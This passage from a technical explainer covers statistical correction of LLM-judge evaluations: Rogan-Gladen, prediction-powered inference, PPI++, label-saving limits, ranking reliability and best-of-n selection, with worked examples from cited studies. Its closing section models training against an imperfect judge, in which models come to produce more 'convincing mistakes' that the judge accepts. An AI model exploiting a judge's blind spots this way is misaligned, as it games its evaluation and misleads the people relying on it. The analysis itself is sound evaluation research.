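If the judge can also call a tie, two error rates are not enough, so Lee and colleagues extend the method with a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each expert label. With three outcomes, this table has six separate rates to estimate, which requires more expert-labeled pairs, including enough that the experts called ties.

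A win rate can still need correcting when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* measured how often a significance test on raw judge scores found a difference between systems that were equally good. With rating scales and most measures of agreement, these false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge's scores are less noisy, its bias is more likely to produce a significant difference. With yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk of a false finding but didn't remove it.

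### The margin of error

The corrected 50% is uncertain for two reasons. The judged pairs are a sample, and so are the labelled pairs that supplied the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine both in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m_B + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m_A] / J²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of judged pairs and t is the corrected rate. The experts preferred A on m_A of the labelled pairs and B on m_B. With 1,000 judged pairs and 100 labelled pairs of each kind, the three terms in the bracket are:

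| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pairs | 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 | 0.000240 | 33% |
| Specificity | 0.5² × 0.78 × 0.22 / 100 | 0.000429 | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.5² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 100 | 0.000049 | 7% |

They add up to 0.000718. Dividing by 0.76² gives a variance of 0.00124, and 1.96 times its square root is 6.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for A's win rate is about 43% to 57%. The interval around the raw 60%, from 57% to 63%, does not contain the true value.

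For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, make a similar adjustment to the observed rate and shift the centre of the interval slightly. The adjustment makes little difference in this example, where the interval becomes 42.5% to 56.8%, but it matters more when a rate is based on ten or twenty labels. Without it, the estimated error rate of a judge that was right on all ten labels would seem to have no uncertainty.

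Running the judge on more pairs shrinks only the first term, so even unlimited verdicts would reduce the margin only from 6.9 points to 5.6. Another 100 labelled pairs in which experts preferred B would reduce it to 5.8, while another 100 in which they preferred A would reduce it only to 6.8, because the sensitivity is already well measured.

Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about 10 labelled pairs of each kind and dividing the rest according to

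m_B / m_A ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)).

In the example the ratio is about 2.2, so a team with 200 labels would aim for 138 pairs that B won and 62 that A won. The margin would fall from 6.9 points to 6.5.

A team often can't get that gain, because nobody knows which kind a pair is until an expert has read it. The team can choose the mix if it already has a pool of labelled pairs and only needs to run the judge on them, or if it wrote the pairs to have a known winner. It shouldn't use the judge's verdicts to find more pairs of the rarer kind. If experts labelled only pairs in which the judge preferred B, the measured specificity would be 100% regardless of the judge's accuracy.

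Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 runs, they used a random tenth of the votes to measure the judge's errors and the rest to check the result. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

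### When the labels alone would do as well

The 200 expert labels can also estimate the win rate directly, if the experts labelled a random sample of the pairs. The margin of error on 200 labels is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 6.9 points.

This is the same margin as before, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts have added no precision. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labelled pairs only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use the fact that experts preferred A on half of them.

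Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats the labels alone. If the judge's errors are evenly spread and it can give unlimited verdicts, it must be at least 85% accurate, even when the two models are equal. At 88% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true win rate is between about 24% and 76%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena pairs was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

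### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the experts' own verdicts as well. It is called prediction-powered inference, and it needs no sensitivity or specificity:

1. The judge reads all the pairs, and experts label a random sample of them.
2. On the labelled pairs, the researcher subtracts the experts' win rate for A from the judge's. The result is the judge's average error.
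3. The researcher subtracts that error from the judge's win rate on the other pairs.

In the example, the judge picks A in 120 of the 200 labelled pairs (98 correctly and 22 wrongly), or 60%. The experts pick A in 100, or 50%. The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by 10 points on these pairs, and subtracting 10 points from its 60% on the other 1,000 pairs gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

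A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight, written λ, on the judge's contribution:

estimate = experts' rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on other pairs − judge's rate on labelled pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The researcher calculates the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.66 here. The judge's verdicts get more weight the more closely they follow the experts'.

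These are the margins of error in the example, in percentage points:

| Method | 1,000 judged pairs | Unlimited judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| PPI++ | 4.9 | 4.4 |

This order holds beyond this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect but better than guessing. It also proves that no method relying only on these yes-or-no verdicts can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

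The paper then compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and the researchers treated a tenth of them as the labelled set. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average. Those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to rule out much. Both judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so PPI++ did better than Rogan-Gladen here mainly because it gave these judges little weight.

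The method becomes unreliable with very few human labels, because the researcher has to estimate λ and the judge's average error from them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* comes with software that does not report a result from fewer than 15 human labels. The paper recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, the level at which adding the judge is worth having about 1.5 times as many human labels. It considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The one-sided judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.60.

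### What kind of labelled set each method needs

Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the pairs under study. Suppose the team instead reuses an old labelled set in which experts preferred A on 80% of pairs. The judge would give A

0.98 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 82.8%

of those, so its average error would be only 2.8 points. Subtracting that from the observed 60% gives 57.2%, still well above the true 50%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 50%, because a different mix of winners doesn't change the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. In their simulations, prediction-powered inference became biased when the labelled set and the test had different true rates, and Rogan-Gladen did not.

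In some ordinary projects, the sample isn't random. Experts may label the pairs that look most interesting or that arrived first. Some ranking projects also choose which models to compare next based on the results so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes that earlier results don't affect which pairs are chosen, and develops a version for rankings where they do.

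Rogan-Gladen instead assumes that the judge recognises A's wins as reliably in one set as in the other, and likewise for B's wins. This is probably false if the old labelled set has easier pairs or other models. As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. Each group needs its own labels.

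### Low J and borrowed error rates

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. Suppose two models are equal and a team has 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 88%, the margin of error is about 7 points. It grows to 18 points if both are 70%, and to 37 points if both are 60%. Over the same range, the margin for PPI++ rises only from 5.0 to 6.8 points, because λ shrinks as the judge gets worse.

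The formula can give a negative pass rate, for example when a judge wrongly passes 22% of bad responses but has passed only 15% of all responses. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it estimated the judge's specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

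Measuring a judge's error rates requires labeled data, so reusing the same rates for every model would save labeling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest to compare the models.

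The judges' J, with 95% intervals, depended on the subject and on whose reasoning they read:

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.397 (0.297 to 0.494) | 0.516 (0.418 to 0.612) | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 (0.551 to 0.728) | 0.671 (0.582 to 0.759) | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 (−0.056 to 0.247) | 0.382 (0.276 to 0.494) | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
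| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 (0.027 to 0.340) | 0.528 (0.415 to 0.639) | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, with 76.6% of the test questions right against 71.8% for Qwen. But Mistral Large accepted only 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers and 98.8% of Qwen's. It passed 69.9% of all Gemma's answers, and correcting that figure with the specificity and sensitivity measured on Qwen gives

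(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.395 + 0.988 − 1) = 0.094 / 0.383 = 25%.

Gemma's estimated accuracy is therefore about 50 points too low. The correction assumes the judge almost never rejects a right answer, so it counts the judge's mistaken rejections as wrong answers from Gemma.

The next table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points. The true lead was 4.8 points.

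| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts give the wrong winner, and the shared correction also gives the wrong winner, by a larger margin. Both intervals lie entirely below zero, so a reader would have no reason to doubt either result. Using separate error rates avoids this false certainty, but the intervals are too wide to be useful, even though this method used twice as many labels. PPI++ gives the right winner but overestimates the lead. For Gemma's answers, it gave these judges little weight and relied mostly on the labelled questions, where Gemma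 probably happened to do better than on the rest.

In the maths results, the shared correction was wrong even though both intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equal, with a true difference of 0.3 points, but the correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither estimate's interval included the true difference. An interval for the difference in J that includes zero may only mean that there were too few labels to detect a difference, so it is not enough to justify a shared correction.

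These judges had an unusually hard task. They couldn't see the final answer, and a model can reach the right option by bad reasoning, so some of the verdicts that count as errors may have been fair assessments of what the judge read. A judge comparing two whole responses will often have a higher J. The arithmetic of borrowed error rates is the same for any judge, though. In terms of accuracy, the bias is

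(true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity) / J of the model that supplied the rates.

Each difference is the judge's rate on the model under study minus its rate on the other model. For a model with a true win rate of 50%, a sensitivity 5 points lower biases the estimate by about −3.3 points if J is 0.76 and by about −8.3 points if J is 0.30.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

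When there are few labels, ruling out implausible error rates can also steady the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood, which estimates how often a model fails, the share of failures the judge catches, and the share of good responses the judge wrongly flags.

Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the three values that make the observed verdicts and labels most probable. In large samples it is as precise as PPI++, but with only a few labels it can give error rates that are far from the truth because they happen to fit the data slightly better. Shen and colleagues first use the labelled set to calculate a range for each error rate, then find the best fit within those ranges.

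Suppose experts found 10 failures and the judge caught 9 of them. The 75% range for the share of failures the judge catches runs from about 71% to 94%, so the method excludes a rate of 50%. With 100 labelled failures, the range would be much narrower.

Using these ranges introduces some bias, because a 75% range has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the true value, and with two such ranges the chance that at least one misses is about 44%. Shen and colleagues accept this bias because the estimates vary less from sample to sample. When failures are rare, an error in estimating how often the judge flags good responses distorts the result most.

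In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method's mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A 9% reduction is about what 10% more labels would give. When the responses were also grouped by the judge's confidence and each group was estimated separately, the error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

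The mathematical analysis covers only the simpler case where each error rate is fixed at a single value. If that value is wrong, the bias remains no matter how much data the team collects, and an unconstrained method eventually does better. The practical version uses ranges that narrow as labels accumulate, which should limit the problem. However, it uses the same labels to set the ranges and fit the model, which the analysis doesn't cover.

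### How many expert labels a judge can save

No statistical method can get more out of the judge's verdicts than they contain. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated the limit for yes-or-no verdicts when experts label a random sample. They asked how many times more labels a team would need to reach the same precision without the judge. For any method that is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box, the answer is at most

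1 / (1 − squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts').

They then proved that the squared correlation can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement with experts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. The result is about the newest models, which are likely to be better than any available judge.

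To see why, suppose 90% of a model's responses pass and a judge is right on 88% of passes and 88% of failures. A judge that passed everything would agree with the experts more often, at 90%. The first judge's verdicts still carry some information, but it wrongly fails more good responses than there are bad ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' labels is 0.33, so adding even unlimited verdicts helps only as much as having 1.5 times as many expert labels. If half the model's responses passed, the same judge's verdicts would help as much as having almost 2.4 times as many.

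High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels a team needs. If experts pass 94% of a model's responses and a judge passes a random 94%, their verdicts match 89% of the time, and the judge's pass rate is correct on average. But the judge's verdicts contain no information about which responses the experts would pass, so the team needs as many expert labels as it would without the judge.

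Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in labels were usually modest. On MT-Bench, adding GPT-4's verdicts helped less than doubling the number of labels would have for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, adding a judge's verdicts helped more than doubling the labels only when judges that were strong at the time evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but still less than doubling the labels when Llama 3.1 405B evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

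The factor-of-two limit depends on several conditions, which often fail:

- The judge may be better than the model. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model does, the limit is four.
- Judging may be much easier than answering, for instance when the judge has a correct reference answer.
- In a pairwise comparison, the evaluated model's score is its win rate. For two equal models that is 50%, and any useful judge agrees with experts more often than that. The one-sided judge in the example could save up to 60% of the labels.
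- Experts may label more pairs from some groups than others. Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely got past a factor of two for the strongest models, compared with giving experts the same groups without a judge.

The third exception is of limited help because judges are least accurate when the models are close in quality. If a judge with evenly spread errors is right on 70% of such pairs, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is 0.16, and adding its verdicts improves the estimate at most as much as having 1.2 times as many human labels would.

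### What to report

Few evaluations include enough information for a reader to make any of these corrections. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. In draft guidelines, the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute now ask for confidence intervals and for steps to deal with judges' errors, but they let researchers choose the method.

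Fiedler's checklist asks for the name of the correction, the error rates with their intervals, and a statement of whether each model had its own labels. For the example in this section, with the 200 labelled pairs drawn at random, a complete report would fit in a short table:

| Item | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Raw win rate for A | 60% (57% to 63%), from 1,000 pairs |
| Corrected win rate for A, PPI++ | 50% (45% to 55%) |
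| Expert labels | 200 random pairs from the same two models; A preferred on 100, B on 100 |
| Sensitivity | 98% (93% to 99%) |
| Specificity | 78% (69% to 85%) |
| Youden's J | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.85) |

Researchers should report the raw win rate as well as the corrected one, because others may want to apply a different correction. The number of labels of each kind matters more than the total, as in the example of the film catalogue with three labels. Researchers should also state what the interval covers, including whether it allows for changes in the judge's verdicts between runs.

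If the report compares two models that were scored separately, Fiedler also asks for the difference in J between them. The calculation should keep the two models' answers to each question together, because some questions are hard for both.

When J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result. In the example, J is reasonably high, but the corrected interval runs from 45% to 55%, which supports only the claim that the evaluation found no clear winner.

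## When an imperfect judge still picks the better model

A judge can give every model the wrong score and still rank them correctly, so a team that only wants to know which model is better doesn't always need an accurate win rate. Two studies, both co-written by Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found very different results on how well this works.

### Rankings that came out wrong

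Dorner and colleagues tested model rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They replaced the answer key with the judge's answers, so a model scored a point whenever it chose the same option as the judge. This is a harsh test because the judge never reads a model's reasoning.

They first used GPT-4, which answers 84% of the exam correctly. To create models whose true order was certain, they took Claude Sonnet's answers and corrected enough of the wrong ones to raise its accuracy by 5 points, and then by 10. GPT-4's answers still produced a badly distorted ranking. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, ranked the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024, and again put many of them in the wrong place. Llama 3 70B was one of the ten, and it got a perfect score because it was graded against its own answers.

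A fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose an exam has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge gets 84 right. Model A gets those 84 and 4 others right, so its true score is 88%. Model B gets those 84 and 10 others right, so its true score is 94%. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, so it gives A 96% and B 90%. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit that condition exactly, but a better model usually gets most of the questions right that a weaker one does.

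If we know only a judge's agreement rate r, the share of each model's responses that it marks correctly, we can be certain it ranks two models in the right order only when their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). With 88% agreement that is 24 points, because the judge could score the better model 12 points too low and the worse one 12 points too high. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%. However, a judge's errors rarely follow this worst-case pattern.

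### Rankings that came out right

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) got much better rankings from pairwise comparison. They took five benchmarks with answer keys, removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, and collected written answers from 10 to 27 models on each benchmark. A judge saw two answers to the same question, without the key, and picked the one it thought more likely to be correct. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

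To turn these choices into a ranking, Remeli and Hardt used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength θ, and predicts that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. If A is stronger than B by 0.405, A wins 60% of the time. If B is also stronger than C by 0.405, then A is stronger than C by 0.81 and should beat it 69% of the time. Software finds the strengths that make the judge's verdicts most probable. Each strength in this study is estimated from about 1,000 comparisons or more, so a few stray verdicts have little effect. The estimates don't require every possible comparison, and on the two largest benchmarks Remeli and Hardt collected only 20% to 30% of them.

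The model assumes that one ranking can explain all the verdicts. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out that this assumption limits where the model applies. A judge with circular preferences doesn't satisfy it.

Remeli and Hardt then compared each ranking with the one from the answer key. They also had gpt-oss-20b grade each answer singly, as correct or incorrect. This table gives the share of model pairs in the wrong order, where guessing would give 50%:

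| Benchmark | Models | Pairwise comparison | Single grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12 | 6% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 9% | 7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7% | 5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 8% | 5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 20% | 38% |

On all but SimpleQA, the Spearman rank correlation between the pairwise ranking and true accuracy was above 0.9.

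### Pairwise comparison is only part of the explanation

Single grading did slightly better than pairwise comparison on four of the five benchmarks, so pairwise comparison can't explain most of these good results. Single grading was also slightly ahead on average with o3, a stronger OpenAI judge.

Comparing answers helped most when the judge knew little about the subject. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. The 20% and 38% aren't quite comparable, since Remeli and Hardt removed unanswered questions from the pairs, while the single grader had to recognise them. But Microsoft's phi-4 showed an even larger difference on MMLU-Pro, where its pairwise ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with −0.09 for its single grades.

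Google's Gemma 3 27B was an exception. On SimpleQA, it ranked models better by grading answers singly (0.67) than by comparing them (0.24), even though it graded poorly, accepting 91% of the answers models attempted. It rejected 8% to 22% of the answers from the three least accurate models but only 1% to 2% of those from the three most accurate.

### Errors that favour the better model

Gemma's grades show that a judge can be wrong about most answers and still rank models well if its errors favour the better models. Something similar happened in the pairwise comparisons. In about 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. Yet when Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only these pairs of answers, their ranking put just 16% of all pairs of models in the wrong order.

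One reason was that some models keep writing after their final answer, repeating it or inventing further questions. Remeli and Hardt call this echo. On BIG-Bench Hard, their detection model flagged echo in 98% of the answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, and in none from GPT-4o. To test whether echo affected the verdicts, they added it to answers that had none. When neither answer had echo, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time. That fell to 29% with echo added to the first answer and rose to 81% with echo added to the second. When only one of the answers was correct, echo had no clear effect.

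So penalising repetition helped the judge to pick the better model, even when it couldn't help the judge to choose between two answers. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found a related pattern in mathematics, where judges tended to favour the model that was more accurate overall, even on problems that it got wrong and its rival got right. Such errors exaggerate the better model's lead but don't change which model ranks higher.

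This help may not last, because a developer could train a weak model to stop repeating itself. The judge would then rank the model higher even though its answers were no more accurate. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models optimised to win comparisons, and they limit their conclusion to questions with a correct answer.

A judge can also rank models correctly if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. Each reported score is then the true score multiplied by Youden's J, plus a constant, so the order is right as long as J is above zero and there are enough verdicts. In the example with 100 questions, the judge's sensitivity differs between the models. It accepts 84 of model A's 88 correct answers (95%) but only 84 of the 94 from model B, the better model (89%).

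Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this on real conversations. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, written by nine models from 2025, and Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking with the one from users' votes:

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Rank correlation (Kendall) | Model pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
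| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed poorly with users' individual votes but ranked the models almost as users did. Both scored the Anthropic models lower than users did and those from Google and OpenAI higher. Users had already ranked the three Anthropic models last and four models from Google and OpenAI first, so these preferences widened the gaps between models without changing their order much. GPT-6 Luna instead scored Anthropic's models about 25 percentage points higher than users did, which moved the users' lowest-ranked models up.

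Collecting more verdicts didn't help the judges with the wrong preferences. In a test on 23 pairs of models where humans clearly preferred one model, Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably picked that model in 22 of them with 25 verdicts. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so in 16 of them, even with as many as 100 verdicts.

Requiring a second judge to agree with GPT-6 Luna removed most of its wrong conclusions, but left only 8 of the 23 comparisons with any conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each made one mistake, and it was the same one, so requiring them to agree didn't catch it.

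These results measure agreement with users' tastes, which may differ from an expert's judgment. Han and Kim ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning switched off, so it might do better in normal use.

### The distance between the models

A judge that favours the weaker model is more likely to pick the wrong one when the two models are close. Suppose its J is 0.76 for both models and it gives the weaker one an extra 5 points. A true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.6, and the extra points reduce it to 2.6, so the better model still comes out ahead. A true gap of 3 points shrinks to 2.3, and the extra points put the weaker model ahead by 2.7.

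Remeli and Hardt made their task easier by removing models until those left on a benchmark were at least one percentage point apart in accuracy. This had only a small effect. When they put the removed models back on GSM8K, increasing the number of models from 27 to 41, the Kendall correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.82.

The total range of ability probably mattered more. Their initial list ran from models with under a billion parameters to Claude Opus 4, and accuracies on SimpleQA ranged from about 4% to 54%. Dorner and colleagues' realistic test used only the ten best models on a leaderboard. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more varied systems can raise a rank correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. A correlation of 0.9 across 27 very different models is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose between the top two.

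Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, studied which judging errors distort a ranking most. In the Bradley-Terry model, changing one verdict changes the fit by the difference in strength between the two competitors, so a wrong verdict on a lopsided pair distorts the ranking more than one on a close pair. They simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but made their errors on different pairs. The rankings got much worse as the errors moved from close pairs to lopsided ones.

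The same pattern appeared with six real judges that ranked school texts by how easy they were to understand, and student essays by quality. On distant pairs, judges that kept their verdict more often when the texts swapped places also tended to rank the texts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90. On close pairs the correlation was only 0.25, which could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, but their rankings were about equally accurate.

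This helps a team that wants a rough ranking of many models, but not a team choosing between two models of similar strength.

### Choosing among responses to one prompt

Best-of-n selection is harder than ranking models because the judge's errors on different prompts can't cancel out. Choosing a good response to one prompt doesn't improve a bad response chosen for another.

In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 captured only 21% of the possible gain in best-of-4 selection despite its overall correlation of 0.47. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, which doesn't help a selector choose among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, not much more than the 25% expected from guessing.

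Landesberg shows that if the scores followed a bell curve and never tied, a judge's recovery (the share of the gain it captures) would equal its correlation within prompts. GPT-5's correlation within prompts was 0.27, so it would have captured 27% of the gain under those conditions. It captured less, partly because many of its scores were tied.

The usual check can hide this weakness. On pairs where neither GPT-5's scores nor the reference scores were tied, GPT-5 preferred the right response 67.6% of the time. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the figure rose to 88.2%. GPT-5 was no better at choosing between good responses, but the figure now also counted its rejections of obviously bad ones.

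Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Turning every 80 into a 70 and every 90 into an 85 may make the average score more accurate, but the same response still ranks first. Across five judges, such corrections raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

A better judge helped. On 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. Landesberg took the reference scores as given, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with experts.

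Showing the judge two responses together has mixed results. It greatly raised recovery in Landesberg's separate best-of-2 test, largely because it removed most of the ties. In a stricter best-of-4 test, the judge compared all six pairs of responses for each prompt, and recovery was lower than with single scores. It fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and by 11 points for GPT-5, even though the comparisons used at least twice as much text. The samples were only 100 and 40 prompts, so a team should test both methods on its own data.

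Most of the responses in the main study came from different models or different system prompts. Products more often generate several responses from one model, and these may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot that used responses from one model, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but captured only 2% of the gain. The 2% figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

### Why selection concentrates a judge's errors

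A judge's accuracy on random responses doesn't apply to the responses it selects. Software keeps the responses that the judge scores highly, which include both good responses and bad ones that it overrates. Overrated responses therefore make up a larger share of what the software keeps than of a random sample.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a simple version, in which a judge accepts or rejects each of n responses and the software picks one of the accepted ones at random. If the judge accepts none, the attempt fails. Let s be the share of all responses that the judge accepts and a the share that are both accepted and correct. The chance of ending with a correct response is

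(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

Suppose 20% of a model's responses are correct and the judge is right on 88% of the good ones and 88% of the bad ones. Then a is 0.176 and s is 0.272, and the chances of a correct result are:

| Responses generated | Perfect judge | Judge with 88% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 4 | 59% | 47% |
| 8 | 83% | 60% |
| 16 | 97% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65% |

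The imperfect judge is nearly as useful as a perfect one when there are few responses to choose from. As the number grows, its chance of picking a correct response levels off at 65%, which is its precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. If only 5% of the responses were correct, the limit would be 28%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also gives precision as the limit for software that keeps generating responses until the judge accepts one.

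If the model can't answer a prompt at all, extra responses only raise the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one, from 12% with one response to 64% with eight. Stopping early can therefore be better if a wrong answer is worse than none. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled this for computer code written by Llama 3.1 8B and found that the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even if generating them cost nothing.

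Picking the highest score can be riskier still. Suppose 2% of responses contain a convincing mistake, and the judge always scores these responses above all others. Software that picks the highest-scoring response will choose one with the mistake on 15% of prompts if it has 8 responses to choose from, and on 73% if it has 64. A labelled set of 100 random responses would contain only about two with the mistake.

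For this reason, a trial with a few responses per prompt may not predict what happens with many. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that such a prediction is generally impossible. As the number of responses per prompt grows, the result depends increasingly on the few highest-scoring responses, and a small trial contains hardly any of those.

Training has the same effect over many rounds, because the model learns to write more of whatever the judge accepts. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are correct, 58% have an obvious mistake and 2% have a convincing one. The judge accepts 88% of the correct responses, 12% of the obvious mistakes and all of the convincing ones. In each round, the model learns to produce exactly the mix that the judge accepted in the round before:

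| Rounds of training | Correct responses | Convincing mistakes | Responses the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2% | 44% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | 89% |
| 10 | 85% | 15% | 90% |
| 20 | 61% | 39% | 93% |

At first the training works very well because it removes the obvious mistakes. After that, the model gets worse while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising. Real training is less tidy, and Landesberg's study didn't measure it, but the example shows why a judge that improves a model early can damage it later.

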